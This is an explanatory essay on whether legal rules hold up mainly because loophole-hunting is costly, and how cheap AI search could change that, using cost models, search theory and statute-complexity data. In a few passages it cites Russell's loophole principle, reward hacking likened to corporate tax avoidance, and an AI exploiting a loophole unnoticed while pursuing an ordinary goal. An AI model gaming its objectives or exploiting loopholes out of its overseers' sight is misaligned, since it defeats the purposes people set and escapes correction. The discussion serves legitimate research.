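# Whether the robustness of legal rules depends on the limited search power of human actors

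## What is the claim, and what does it mean for a legal rule to be robust?

A loophole is a gap or quirk in the wording of the law that lets people follow the letter of a rule while defeating what lawmakers intended. The best-known cases come from tax, though lawyers also look for loopholes in financial regulation, export controls and asylum law. Finding one usually takes an expert, and experts are expensive. Some people who write about AI think statutes keep working mostly because of this expense, so rules would weaken badly once machines could find loopholes for almost nothing. Others think the expense never mattered much, because rules are protected mainly by judges, officials and people's own reluctance to exploit loopholes.

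In 2017, for example, the US Congress capped the property taxes that people could deduct from their taxable income. The cap started in 2018, and someone had the idea that homeowners could pay their 2018 property tax in December 2017 and deduct it under the old rules. On December 27 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, announced that the deduction might be allowed if the tax had been both assessed by the local government and paid by the homeowner in 2017. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021) writes in *The Coming AI Hackers* that most of the time the trick was not legal.

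### Loopholes, exploits and robustness

A legal rule attaches a consequence to a set of facts. For example, a person who pays property tax during the year may deduct it up to a limit. The purpose of a rule is the effect its authors wanted. An exploit is a course of action that at least arguably satisfies the rule's wording but defeats its purpose. A loophole is the feature of the text that makes the exploit possible. In the property tax case, the loophole was the delay before the cap took effect, and the exploit was paying early. The qualifier "at least arguably" is needed because the IRS read the law less generously than many early payers had probably hoped.

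Sometimes a loophole lies in several rules together. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" used Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to shift an American company's profits to places with little or no tax. Someone could have read any one country's statute carefully and still missed the loophole.

A mistake in a statute is not always a loophole. According to Schneier, a drafting error in the same 2017 tax law left the families of dead service members with surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Nobody could use that error to pay less.

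A law's purpose can be hard to identify because legislators want different things. The 2017 law also contained a special tax break for oil and gas investment partnerships. An investor who uses it does not defeat the purpose of whoever wrote the clause. Schneier classifies such provisions as hacks of the legislative process, not of the tax code. Making loopholes easier to find would change little about these provisions, since the beneficiaries knew about the tax breaks before the bill passed.

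Avoidance means reducing an obligation by arranging one's affairs within the wording of the law. Evasion means breaking the law, usually by concealment or false statement. Paying a property tax bill early is avoidance, and backdating the receipt is evasion. *A History of Tax Avoidance* (2024), a talk to tax advisers, suggests that "fraud" would be a more honest word for evasion. *The Problem of Personal Income Tax Avoidance*, a law review article, counts as avoidance every conscious attempt to use a provision or a gap in the law, whether or not it succeeds. It also includes choices that the law openly allows, such as buying tax-exempt securities, so a lot of avoidance involves no exploit.

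The robustness of a rule is the share of its intended effect that survives when the people it governs try to get round it. Suppose a legislature designs a tax to raise $100 million a year. If it raises $80 million once people have rearranged their affairs to avoid it, its robustness is 80%. Counting loopholes is a poor way to estimate this number, because a loophole reduces robustness only if people use it, and a single one can ruin a statute if everybody does.

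### Three versions of the claim

The argument is about what happens to a legal rule's robustness as the effort needed to find an exploit falls towards zero, while the courts, the penalties and people's attitudes stay the same.

- The strong version: rules work only because exploits are costly to find. Whole areas of law hold up because hiring lawyers to get round them costs more than it saves, and R(0) is close to zero.
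- The moderate version: search cost is one protection among several. R(0) is lower than R is today, by an amount that differs a lot from rule to rule.
- The sceptical version: search cost matters little, because courts and motives do the work. R(0) is about what R is now.

The best evidence for the strong version would be a rule that held for decades, then failed soon after someone published a way around it, while nothing else changed. Evidence against the strong version would include a well-known exploit that hardly anybody uses, or one that a court or agency shut down without any change to the rule's wording. The property tax trick is a modest example of the latter. It must have been easy to find, but it mostly failed because the tax authority did not accept the reading it depended on.

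The sceptical version would be undermined if a rule's effectiveness fell sharply soon after search became easier, in a field where judges and penalties had stayed the same. Well-known exploits that go unused for years would support it, provided the people who could profit from them had heard of them.

The moderate version is the hardest to refute, because almost any result fits a claim that some rules would weaken somewhere. It is not much use unless it specifies in advance which rules would weaken first. The natural prediction is that rules would weaken most where other protections are weak, for instance where a clerk applies the rule without considering its purpose, or where the harm is complete before a court can act. If easy search weakened every kind of rule about equally, that prediction would be wrong.

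All of this evidence covers only the exploits somebody found, and nobody can count the rest. The courts' record also comes from a period when new exploits arrived about as fast as human lawyers could think of them, so good results then don't guarantee good results with a hundred times as many exploits.

### Who has argued it

Schneier's 2021 essay is the fullest early statement of the claim. Schneier treats the tax code as a kind of code that takes in financial information and produces an amount owed. Like software, it has bugs, some of which are vulnerabilities that people can exploit for profit. Tax attorneys and accountants are the hackers who read every line looking for them. Schneier argues that no set of rules will ever be free of such vulnerabilities. He appeals to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but this can only be an analogy, because the theorem concerns formal systems that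 can express arithmetic, and a statute isn't one. On his account, the damage has been limited because the hackers were human, and looking for new hacks "requires expertise, time, creativity, and luck." A machine that could read all the world's tax codes would not face the same limits.

Schneier does not hold the strong version, though that sounds like it. The essay also lists reputation and fear of punishment among the things that restrain human hackers, and it uses the property tax story as an example of a successful repair. Schneier worries mainly about the volume of exploits. Legislatures, courts and tax authorities deal with exploits at the pace people find them, and in *When AIs Start Hacking*, a shorter piece from the same month, Schneier writes that the IRS cannot deal with dozens of newly discovered loopholes, let alone thousands. This mechanism differs from the one in the strong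 version, because the difficulty of search would protect the institutions that repair the rules by keeping their caseload down. Courts could then look adequate today and fail later, even if they reasoned just as well. Schneier expects the defence to win in the long run, because anyone can run the same search on a bill before it becomes law, but the danger lies in the years when old statutes are still in force.

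The essay's treatment of ambiguity has held up less well. In 2021 Schneier assumed that someone would have to put the rules into a form a computer could understand before an AI could hack them, so ambiguous law would be safe for a while. O'Keefe et al. (2025), who propose building AI agents that follow the law, regard that sort of assumption as outdated. They write that much legal scholarship underrates the ability of AI systems to reason about open-textured law, meaning law whose terms have no precise boundaries. Schneier's essay also holds that flexible norms are easier to hack than rigid rules because they leave more room for interpretation. If both claims are right, vague laws have lost their temporary protection from AI and are still easier to hack than precise ones.

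Schneier's book *A Hacker's Mind* extended the framework to finance, politics and other fields. According to *New Book*, Schneier's announcement of it, the book ended with AIs that find loopholes in tax and financial rules. Schneier called this mostly science fiction at the time. In *AI doesn’t have to go rogue to break the world*, an op-ed published by the news site CyberScoop on November 9, Schneier (2026) describes it as starting to happen. The op-ed separates two cases. A person might tell an AI to search the tax codes for profitable loopholes, or an AI might come upon a loophole while pursuing some ordinary goal. Schneier thinks the accidental case is worse because people might never learn of it. That case is also hard to explain in terms of the effort of searching, since nobody decides to search.

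AI safety researchers had reached a similar conclusion by studying machines. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set out a "loophole principle". Roughly, it holds that people cannot in general write prohibitions that will constrain a sufficiently intelligent machine with a reason to get round them. Russell attributes this to the difficulty of specifying objectives completely and correctly. His remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about the true objective and so defer to people, rather than to draft better prohibitions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explicitly makes the comparison with law. It says that a profit-seeking corporation with a large team of lawyers looking for ways to avoid tax is doing what AI researchers call reward hacking, which is scoring well on a goal in a way its designers did not intend.

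These arguments concern the ability to find loopholes more than the cost of finding them, and they apply only partly to statutes. In Russell's case the prohibition binds the machine itself, whereas in tax law the AI is usually a tool, and a person still has to sign the return and take responsibility for it.

Scott Shapiro, who teaches law and philosophy at Yale, comes closest to combining the legal and technical sides. In a March 2026 interview, TalksOnLaw's *Law as Code*, Shapiro warned that people could use AI to find and exploit weak points in legal codes much as hackers exploit software bugs. The course notes for the interview, *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, explain that if legal codes resemble programming languages, a tool that can work out what the law requires can also work out how to get a desired result while staying inside the text. Shapiro regards this double use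 as inevitable. The main example is a private contract, the J.Crew transaction, in which sophisticated parties used the wording of debt documents against creditors. Lawyers have always searched such documents for technical openings, and AI would speed up the search. *Posting Through the Singularity* (Shapiro, 2026), a November article for the legal site Lawfare, traces the idea to a Yale class about the logical tools that computer scientists use to verify software.

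Two other formulations from 2026 are more careful about what courts can do. In *AIs Hacking the Law*, Schneier quotes researchers who have used language models to look for flaws in German law. They accept that courts absorb most exploits through interpretation, and add that vulnerabilities "rarely surface in the first place." They believe cheap AI search could make vulnerabilities surface more often. This is almost exactly the moderate version of the claim.

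*Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) summarises a paper by Sadler and Sherburn, who borrow a term from computer security, where a zero-day is a flaw that the developer does not know about and so has had no time to fix. A legal zero-day has to be a new discovery about the law that has a large effect on society before any litigation could. It cannot come from inside the legal system, as an executive order does, and it must take a long time to put right. The property tax trick would fail this test, because an agency announcement dealt with it. The definition covers exactly the exploits that courts and agencies would be too slow to stop, so it is a useful target for testing, but it does not show how common such exploits are.

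### The case that law is not code

All of this depends on the comparison between statutes and software, which many lawyers reject. In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale objects to treating legal practice as an algorithm that applies set rules to facts and produces an agreement or a litigation position.

The objection is that an exploit in law is an argument, and an argument can lose. A computer runs whatever its code permits, so a flaw that lets an intruder in works regardless of what the programmer intended. A statute does nothing until somebody reads it and acts on it, and that reader can ask what the rule was for. If a machine produces ten thousand candidate exploits overnight, someone still has to put each one to a tax inspector or a judge. On this view, people are restrained by the prospect that the argument will fail, with penalties and legal bills to follow, rather than by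 any shortage of search power.

The objection also doesn't depend on anybody being able to write perfect rules. *Badminton, taxes, regulation …. and the people’s justice* (2012), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, doubts that watertight rules are possible even in principle. It shares this premise with Schneier but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that because the wording will always have loopholes, enforcers need discretion to punish people who knew they were at or over the line and didn't care. The post acknowledges that some of those people will be technically innocent, and that defenders of the rule of law find this appalling.

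Schneier mostly treats ambiguity as an advantage for the hacker, but a vague rule also gives the judge room to say no. He partly concedes this in *Everything Is Hackable*, where he observes that a court applying an old law to a new situation is hacking the law too.

*Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, rejects as misguided the common view that loopholes exist because it is so hard to write a law whose words exactly match its purpose. If that is right, much of what an AI would find is not mistakes to be corrected, and the analogy with software bugs starts from a false assumption.

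The other half of the sceptical case concerns motives, and Schneier again supplies some of the material. According to the 2026 op-ed, people always leave their instructions incomplete, but this rarely matters because the listener understands the context and usually acts in good faith. If you ask someone for coffee, they don't buy you a coffee plantation. Many taxpayers presumably treat a statute in the same spirit and would not look for a way round it, however easy the search became.

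The objection is weak because it depends on a thoughtful reader always being there. Shapiro points out that managers, benefits administrators and compliance staff apply much of American law before judges or outside lawyers do. Every day they settle questions such as which expenses an employee's flexible spending account will reimburse. Shapiro's company translates employee-benefit rules like these into formal logic and uses a theorem prover to work out what follows. Such rules come very close to running as code, and nobody asks about their purpose unless a dispute breaks out. Shapiro thinks the same method would be a mistake for negligence or due process, where lawyers cannot reduce the question to a list of conditions and must remain free to dispute the machine's answer.

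## Which costs stand between a loophole and its use?

A loophole can sit in a statute for decades without doing harm. To use it, someone has to notice it, decide that it probably works, rearrange their affairs to fit it and risk a fight with the authorities. Easy search would remove only the first of these obstacles. How much that would weaken a rule depends on how large the other obstacles are and how many exploits remain undiscovered.

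### Who pays for what

An exploit costs money at five points:

- Finding it (F). Someone has to notice the loophole and think of a way to use it.
- Checking it (V). A search produces only a candidate. Somebody then has to work out whether a court would accept it and whether it makes commercial sense.
- Carrying it out (C). The user sets up companies, signs contracts, moves money or gives up a better business arrangement.
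- Defending it (D). If the authorities object, the user pays lawyers and loses time.
- Bearing the loss if it fails (L). The user has to meet the original obligation after all. L is whatever comes on top, such as a penalty or a damaged reputation.

Whoever finds the exploit bears the search cost once, however many people use it. Most of the checking also has to be done only once, because one legal analysis serves everybody in the same position, though each user still has to confirm that their own facts fit. Each user bears the other three costs separately. Users can share the cost of a test case, but then they win or lose together.

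An exploit is an idea, so copying it takes little effort. Alstadsæter, Kopczuk and Telle (2018), in *Social Networks and Tax Avoidance*, found that when one person in Norway used a legal tax shelter, others in their social network became more likely to use it. According to the Research Council of Norway's summary of the research, shareholders could move their shares tax-free into a newly created holding company during 2005, and so avoid or defer later taxes on dividends and capital gains. The Council also gives several possible reasons for the spread: people may learn about the shelter from relatives, fellow shareholders or a shared accountant, but they may also feel less stigma once others have used it, or find it cheaper to set up. The study therefore shows that exploits spread between people, but it doesn't establish that ignorance had held the later users back.

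Copying a loophole doesn't use up the profit. When traders notice the same asset selling at two prices, their trades push the prices together until no profit remains. Partnoy (2019) argues in *The Law of Two Prices* that exploiting differences in regulation doesn't have this effect, because the difference in regulatory cost keeps the prices apart. The thousandth user of a tax exploit can save as much as the first, unless the exploit's popularity attracts the tax authority's attention.

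### When an exploit is worth using

Suppose n people could each save S by using an exploit, and that it has a probability p of surviving, either because nobody challenges it or because it wins. If D is the average cost of defence per user, the search pays for itself when

n × [pS − C − D − (1 − p)L] > F + V

The bracket is the amount each user expects to gain, and the right-hand side is the one-off cost.

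Suppose an exploit has a 50% chance of surviving and saves each user $40,000 if it does. Carrying it out costs $10,000, and failure adds a $10,000 penalty. Leaving aside the costs of checking and defence for now, each user's expected gain is $5,000, which is $20,000 in expected savings minus the $10,000 cost and $5,000 in expected penalties. If the searcher collects all of that gain, a $200,000 search needs 40 users to break even, while a $200 search needs one. A promoter who can charge only a fifth of the gain needs 200 users for the expensive search, and more if people copy the idea without paying.

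Now suppose the chance of survival is 25%. Each user expects to save $10,000, pays $10,000 and expects to lose $7,500 in penalties, for an average loss of $7,500. No sensible person would use the exploit, even if someone gave it to them. With these numbers, it becomes worthwhile only above a 40% chance of survival, and the cost of finding it doesn't affect that threshold.

The size of the saving matters in a similar way. At a 50% chance of survival, someone who pays for the $200,000 search alone must save more than $430,000 to come out ahead. If the search costs $200, they must save more than $30,400. The cheaper search makes the loophole worthwhile for people whose savings fall between those amounts, but anyone who would save less than $30,000 stays out however cheap the search becomes. The strong version of the claim is true of a rule only if the bracket is positive for most of the people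 the rule governs.

Once search is cheap, checking can be the main obstacle. If a proper legal opinion on the 50% exploit costs $50,000, the expensive search needs 50 users and the cheap one needs 11. Cheap and reliable checking would make the 25% exploit worthwhile. A user who could find out in advance whether it would survive would drop it three times in four, losing nothing, and otherwise spend $10,000 to save $40,000. That is worth $7,500 on average before paying for the check. But if the outcome depends on how a judge will react to a new argument, more research may not settle it.

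The 25% example also assumes that cheap search doesn't affect the chance of survival. It might, because of the volume of exploits that worries Schneier. Suppose 25% is a user's chance of winning a challenge, and the authorities used to challenge everybody. If there are now so many new exploits that they can challenge only half the users, the overall chance of survival rises to 62.5%, and each user now expects to gain $11,250.

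### When a searcher should stop

So far the example has treated the search as a single purchase, but in practice people look in one place, then another, and have to decide when to give up. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a general version of this problem. A searcher faces closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown size, and knows the odds for each box. The searcher opens them one at a time, paying a fee for each, and at the end keeps only the best prize. For a taxpayer, a box might be one area of tax law, and the prize the value of the best exploit in it.

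Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, z. This is the value of the prize already in hand at which opening the box would be only just worth the fee. If there is no delay, z is the number that solves

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

where c is the fee, x is the unknown prize and E means the average over all the possible prizes. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the box would improve on z. The best strategy is to open the box with the highest reservation price next, and to stop once the best prize so far is worth more than the reservation price of every closed box.

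If a box contains either a prize R, with probability q, or nothing, the formula becomes z = R − c/q, where c/q is the average cost of finding one prize among such boxes. Suppose one area of law in a hundred contains an exploit like the one with 40 users, which is worth $200,000 in total. If each area costs $3,000 to read, the reservation price is −$100,000 and nobody opens the first box. At $2,000 the searcher breaks even, which is the $200,000 search described earlier. At $2 the reservation price is $199,800, and it makes sense to keep opening boxes until an exploit turns up.

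As the fee falls towards zero, each reservation price rises towards the largest prize its box could contain. A searcher who can open boxes for free never settles for a good exploit while an unopened box might hold a better one. A lower fee therefore improves the exploits people use as well as increasing their number. A taxpayer who would once have stopped at a 50% chance of survival might carry on and find an exploit with an 80% chance, which on the same figures is worth $20,000. So the conclusion that free search changes nothing holds for a particular weak exploit, or for a rule whose exploits are all weak, but not for a rule with better exploits that nobody has found yet.

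Weitzman's rule also favours long shots. In one of the paper's examples, a company can research either of two technologies. The first costs 15 and will save 100 or 55 with equal probability. The second costs 20 and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240, and otherwise saves nothing. After accounting for delays and interest, the first is worth 55.5 on its own and the second only 19.7, but the company should start with the second. If it succeeds, the company can stop, and if it fails, the company can still research the first. By the same logic, a rational searcher would start with the parts of the law where an exploit is unlikely but would be very valuable.

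Weitzman's model fits a taxpayer choosing a single structure better than it fits promoters, who can sell every exploit they find and should keep searching as long as they expect each box to earn more than it costs to open. Weitzman concedes that many of the assumptions are unrealistic, and two omissions matter a lot for AI. The model leaves out parallel search, and it leaves out learning about one box from another, although a badly drafted clause is a good reason to read the clauses around it.

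Opening one of Weitzman's boxes also reveals exactly what the prize is worth, but someone who finds an exploit still doesn't know whether it will survive. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studies a version in which the searcher can take a box without looking inside, which saves the inspection fee but risks disappointment. Some people would presumably use a cheap exploit without checking it first. In the 50% example, a perfect check would raise a user's expected gain from $5,000 to $15,000, so the user would do better to skip the check if it cost more than $10,000.

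### Few exploits or many

Whether easy search does lasting damage depends on how many exploits there are. Suppose a statute contains ten, and each search has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding any given one. After 10,000 searches, the chance that any remain undiscovered is about 1 in 2,000. If lawmakers patch each exploit as it appears, easy search soon makes the statute more robust than before.

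Large systems don't seem to behave like this. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, set out to explain why failures in IBM's mainframe operating systems declined so slowly with testing. Measurements had found that after t tests, the chance of the next test failing was about k/t, where k is a constant, so doubling the number of tests only halved the failure rate. One might expect an exponential decline instead, because the probability that a single bug goes unnoticed through t random tests is e^(−Et), where E is the share of tests that trigger it.

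Brady and colleagues showed that the two facts are compatible. Almost any test will trigger some of the bugs in a large program, while others need a rare combination of inputs. Testing removes the easy ones quickly, and the remaining bugs are increasingly hard to find. The individual exponentials add up to k/t over a wide range, and if the program starts with N0 bugs, roughly N0 − k log t are left. They also proved that testing removes the smallest number of bugs consistent with passing the tests.

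Suppose legal exploits follow the same pattern, with k equal to 100. After 10,000 searches, the next search has a 1% chance of finding an exploit, so at $2,000 a search each discovery costs about $200,000. If the price falls to $2 a search, the $20 million that paid for the first 10,000 searches will pay for 10 million. Going from 10,000 searches to 10 million uncovers about 690 more exploits, by which point each discovery takes about 100,000 searches and costs about $200,000 again. Making search a thousand times cheaper therefore produces a large but limited number of new exploits, far fewer than a thousand times as many, and many flaws may still remain.

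The mathematics used for software assumes that somebody fixes every bug as soon as a test reveals it. But a taxpayer who finds an exploit has an incentive to keep quiet and use it, so 690 discoveries could mean 690 exploits in use at once.

The number of lawyers who have already read the tax code is also weak evidence that they have found most of its loopholes. Brady and colleagues observe that a new tester often finds several important bugs quite quickly in a well-tested program, because each tester covers only part of the possible inputs. An AI system that reads statutes differently from a tax lawyer would be a new tester in this sense. Changes in the world can also expose loopholes in a statute. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of programmes that pay people to report software bugs, likens defects to genes whose effects appear only when the environment changes.

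New flaws can also appear while people are removing the old ones. Brady and colleagues analyse this case in biological evolution, where mutation keeps adding defects, so selection can only reduce the failure rate towards a floor set by the mutation rate. New legislation, including the patches themselves, can add flaws to a statute in the same way. If a rule starts with 100 exploits, and each patch removes one but creates half a new one on average, lawmakers will need 200 patches in total. If each patch creates 0.9 of a new exploit, they will need 1,000, and if it creates one or more, they can expect never to finish.

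A simple formula can help estimate which situation a body of law is in. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* describes it and attributes it to Geer, a computer security specialist. Two teams search the same system with equal effort, the second looking only for flaws the first missed. If they find n1 and n2 flaws, the system originally had about n1² / (n1 − n2). Finds of 80 and then 60 imply 320 flaws. Finds of 80 and then 79 would imply 6,400, so removing the first 80 would hardly have mattered. A legislature could run this test on a bill before passing it. The estimate would probably be too low, because the first team takes the easy flaws and leaves the second with harder ones. For software, the LessWrong post *Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts that AI search will eventually favour defenders, after a rough 2026 and 2027.

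### Fleischer's constraints

Legal scholars asked why people leave so many exploits unused well before the question involved AI. Victor Fleischer's article *Regulatory Arbitrage*, whose abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), defines its subject as exploiting the gap between a deal's economics and its regulatory treatment. The parties restructure the deal to reduce their regulatory costs while keeping the economics much the same. For example, a company might run best as a Delaware corporation but incorporate in Bermuda to save tax. Fleischer considers this perfectly rational as long as the saving exceeds the extra transaction costs.

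*Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman 2019) sets out Fleischer's five constraints on regulatory arbitrage. Legal constraints are rules written to defeat planning, such as provisions that let a court judge a deal by its substance rather than its form. Transaction costs include bargaining, monitoring the other side and dealing with information that only the other side has. Professional constraints come from lawyers' concern for their reputations, and ethical constraints from their moral obligations when they advise on legal but aggressive strategies. Political constraints arise because large deals often need government approval, and a company that annoys officials may suffer for it later. Fleischer doubts that the professional and ethical constraints have much effect, and calls the question "almost quaint" given how common regulatory arbitrage is.

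This list hardly covers the cost of discovering loopholes. Fleischer includes "search costs" among the transaction costs, but as a cost of dealing in a market, where the search is usually for someone to deal with. Most of the five constraints make an exploit more costly to carry out or less likely to survive. If Fleischer is right about what holds sophisticated companies back, cheap search would change little for them because they can already afford good lawyers, but the question of what holds back everyone else remains open.

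Pollman thinks gaps between laws are plentiful and asks why companies don't exploit more of them. Part of the answer is that laws come in bundles. A company that moves to a country for its tax rate also gets that country's workforce and access to investors. Public opinion matters too. Uber kept its costs down by classifying its drivers as non-employees, and in 2017, after a string of scandals, London's transport authority refused to renew its licence. Uber got a licence back the next year, on stricter terms. The scandals involved much more than how Uber classified its drivers, so the case is weak evidence that the public punishes companies simply for exploiting loopholes. Pollman also accepts that the public has to know about an exploit before it can object, so public opinion offers little protection against tax arrangements that few people know about.

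David Schizer's *Frictions as a constraint on tax planning* (2001) gives the clearest evidence that carrying-out costs can protect a rule. It compares two sections of the US tax code. Section 1259 taxes investors who lock in the gain on an asset without selling it. Section 1260 targets investors who use derivatives, contracts whose value follows some other asset, to get the returns of certain funds without owning them. In theory, taxpayers can avoid either rule by accepting a modest change in their economic return. They commonly avoid section 1259 but rarely avoid section 1260, because securities dealers can't supply the derivative needed to avoid it. Tax planners knew how to avoid both rules, so the difference can't be due to search cost.

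Obstacles of this kind can also send people to a different exploit, so they protect the rule only if the alternatives are expensive too. Gentry and Schizer, in *Frictions and Tax-Motivated Hedging*, examined 61 public offerings of exchangeable securities between 1993 and 2001, worth $24 billion in total. Taxpayers can use these securities to hedge against a fall in the value of their shares. The study found considerable non-tax costs, which helps explain why taxpayers often prefer private contracts with derivatives dealers.

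### Telling search cost apart from the rest

The spread of AI will be a poor test of which cost matters, because a system that finds exploits can also help check them and draft the documents, and any of these could explain why a rule weakened. Publishing an exploit is a cleaner test because it lowers only the search cost. If that cost was protecting the rule, use should rise after publication, even among people with no connection to earlier users. If dealers can't supply the derivative, publication should make no difference.

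Another test is to compare rules by how many people they affect. A loophole has to be found only once, so the difficulty of searching protects rules that few people would profit from avoiding. If that difficulty is the main protection, the loopholes in use today should be concentrated where there are many potential users or very large sums at stake, and easier searching should spread their use to obscure rules, such as a licensing scheme in a small industry. If the main protection is a cost that every user bears, obscure rules should hold up about as well as they do now, even if searching becomes easier.

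The weakest arguments people are willing to risk are also evidence of why a rule has weakened. In the worked example, nobody uses an exploit with less than a 40% chance of survival, however much the search costs. Abolishing the $10,000 penalty would lower that threshold to 25%. So if a rule weakens because search costs have fallen, courts should see more exploits, but none with worse odds than people would have risked before. A wave of cases that were always likely to lose would suggest that penalties had stopped deterring people, or that users had stopped checking their odds.

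## Does the complexity of statutes hide loopholes or create them?

A complicated statute takes longer to search than a simple one, so complexity makes loopholes harder to find. It probably also creates more of them, because many loopholes arise where two or more provisions interact. If AI removes the difficulty of searching, complexity will no longer hide loopholes, but the extra ones it created will remain.

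### How researchers measure complexity

The crudest measure of complexity is word count. US federal statutes grew from 14 million words in 1994 to 21.2 million in 2018, according to *Chicago-Kent Professor Measures Quantifiable Growth of Modern Law*, an article from Chicago-Kent College of Law. German federal statutes grew from 4.5 million words to 7.4 million. US federal regulations, the detailed rules that agencies write, grew from 43.9 million words in 1998 to 84.3 million in 2019.

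Legal texts also nest provisions inside one another. For *A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code* (2025), Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues compiled a dataset of the US Code, the official collection of federal statutes, from 1926 to 2023. The Code is divided into about 50 titles, each on a broad subject, and a title can have up to 11 levels of nesting. Since 1994 most titles have grown mainly in breadth, with more provisions at each level.

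Cross-references matter because a reader often can't understand one section without looking up another. Bommarito and Katz (2010), in *A Mathematical Approach to the Study of the United States Code*, mapped the Code as a network, with a link for each citation from one section to another. In March 2010 it had 85,921 links. Katz and Bommarito (2013), in *Measuring the Complexity of the Law*, then ranked the Code's titles by how hard they would be to learn, using their structure, language and cross-references. Outterson (2013), in *Empirical proof health law is complex*, reports that Title 42, which covers public health and welfare, ranked as the hardest. Tax law came second by a substantial margin.

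*Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) applied network methods to regulations as well as statutes in the US and Germany. References from one US regulation to another rose by 159% between 1998 and 2019. The method counts only references to particular sections, so it misses references to whole chapters. It also misses links created when one law relies on a term that another defines. A shared definition can matter as much as a citation, because changing who counts as a "resident" changes every rule that relies on that definition.

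Entropy measures how varied the wording is. If p is the share of a text that a given word makes up, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the different words. A text that repeats one word 100 times has an entropy of 0, and a text of 100 different words has an entropy of about 6.6. Bommarito and Katz treat entropy as a rough guide to how varied a section's concepts are. They found an average of 5.89 per section in 2008 and a shift towards higher values by 2010. Jeong and colleagues found a long decline for the Code as a whole, which they interpret as the language becoming more standardised. The two results can both be right, because Jeong and colleagues divide the entropy by the highest value the vocabulary allows. Still, someone who wanted to show that the law was getting more complex, or less, could pick the measure to suit.

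Other researchers try to count the rules themselves. *Law Is Code* (Li, Azar and colleagues, 2015) counted conditional statements, much as software engineers do to judge how hard a program is to follow, and found that the number had grown substantially over time. RegData, a dataset from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, counts words such as "shall" and "must" that signal an obligation or a ban.

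*The Tax Complexity Index* (Hoppe, Schanz and colleagues, 2023) uses a survey of tax consultants to measure the complexity of taxation for multinational companies. It separates the complexity of the tax code from that of the surrounding procedures, such as audits and appeals. According to the Tax Foundation, a think tank, respondents to the 2020 survey reported that complexity had increased since 2018 in 58 of 110 countries. *2024 Global Tax Complexity Survey* (Gerdes, Harst and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer round. Taxand, a network of tax advisers, reports that many respondents in OECD countries thought growing complexity was harming business decisions. Language models can now do some of this scoring, and *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) cites evidence that their ratings of bills correlate with those of experts.

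None of these measures counts loopholes. Shuffling all the words in a section would not change its entropy. Deleting "not" could reverse a rule's meaning while barely affecting its length, nesting or citations.

### How loopholes multiply

Suppose a subsidiary pays its foreign parent company $10 million on an investment that has features of both a loan and a share. The subsidiary's country treats the payment as interest and lets the subsidiary deduct it. The parent's country treats it as a dividend and exempts it, on the assumption that the subsidiary has already paid tax on the profit. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they leave the $10 million untaxed.

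The number of combinations of legal provisions grows much faster than the number of provisions. A set of 1,000 provisions contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. If the set grows by half, which is roughly how much US statutes grew between 1994 and 2018, the number of pairs more than doubles and the number of groups of three more than triples. In *Hacking the Tax Code*, Schneier blames some of the tax code's bugs on the "exponentially huge number of ways" its parts interact. Schneier also asks whether a machine that read the whole tax code would find dozens of vulnerabilities or millions.

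Counting pairs of provisions can't show whether complexity hides loopholes or creates them, because most provisions have nothing to do with each other. A rule about meat inspection is unlikely to combine with one about bankruptcy fees to produce a tax shelter. Bommarito and Katz's figures imply that the Code had about 50,000 sections in 2010, which form about 1.27 billion pairs. Citations joined at most 86,000 of these pairs, or about one in 15,000. The number of pairs that affect each other is presumably between 86,000 and 1.27 billion, a range too wide to be much use.

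Whether complexity also hides loopholes depends on how fast their number grows. Suppose a statute's 1,000 provisions contain 10 exploitable pairs, and checking a pair costs $1. Someone who checks pairs at random will spend about $50,000 per exploit. If the statute doubles to 2,000 provisions, the number of pairs roughly quadruples to about 2 million, so the cost per exploit rises unless the number of exploitable pairs also quadruples.

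- If every pair is as likely to contain an exploit as before, there are now 40 exploits, and each still costs about $50,000 to find. Complexity has created loopholes without hiding any.
- If the new provisions cover an unrelated subject and have 10 exploits of their own, there are now 20, and each costs about $100,000 to find. Complexity has done both.

If AI cuts the price of a check to a tenth of a cent, those costs fall to about $50 and $100. The longer statute then has two to four times as many exploits as the shorter one and almost no extra protection. Complexity may have made some rules more robust in the past, but this is the best argument that it will make them less robust once search is cheap.

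### Does length protect the code?

Li and colleagues write that no single person can fully comprehend the US legal code. Its length still gives little protection against large companies, because reading it costs little compared with what they have at stake. At 100 words a minute, one person would need about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, to read the 24.2 million words that Bommarito and Katz counted in 2010. At $500 an hour, that would cost $2 million. A tax planner could skip most of the code but would also need to read the regulations and court decisions. A big advisory firm can divide the cost among thousands of clients.

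A statute's length also does little to predict where people look for exploits. *Is the Tax Code the longest Title?*, a post about the US Code, finds that the tax title isn't the largest on any of its measures of size. Title 42 has more words and more sections, and Title 23 has more words per section. Tax law presumably attracts so many planners because of the money at stake, so comparing titles is a poor test. A shorter tax code might have even more people exploiting it.

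Li and colleagues found that appropriations acts, which authorise government spending, are very long but only loosely connected to the rest of the Code. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, is long and closely connected. Adding 100 pages to an appropriations act would probably give a searcher more to read without creating many new loopholes. A one-sentence change to a definition used throughout the Code could create many loopholes while adding little to read.

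A better test would use a law that became easier to read while its substance stayed about the same. Congress sometimes does this through positive law codification, in which it re-enacts a whole title of the U.S. Code in a tidier form. According to Li and colleagues, codification brings related provisions together and removes obsolete ones. If the difficulty of reading a title had been protecting it, people should exploit it more after codification. Codifiers also correct drafting errors, so the test would have to exclude exploits that depended on those errors.

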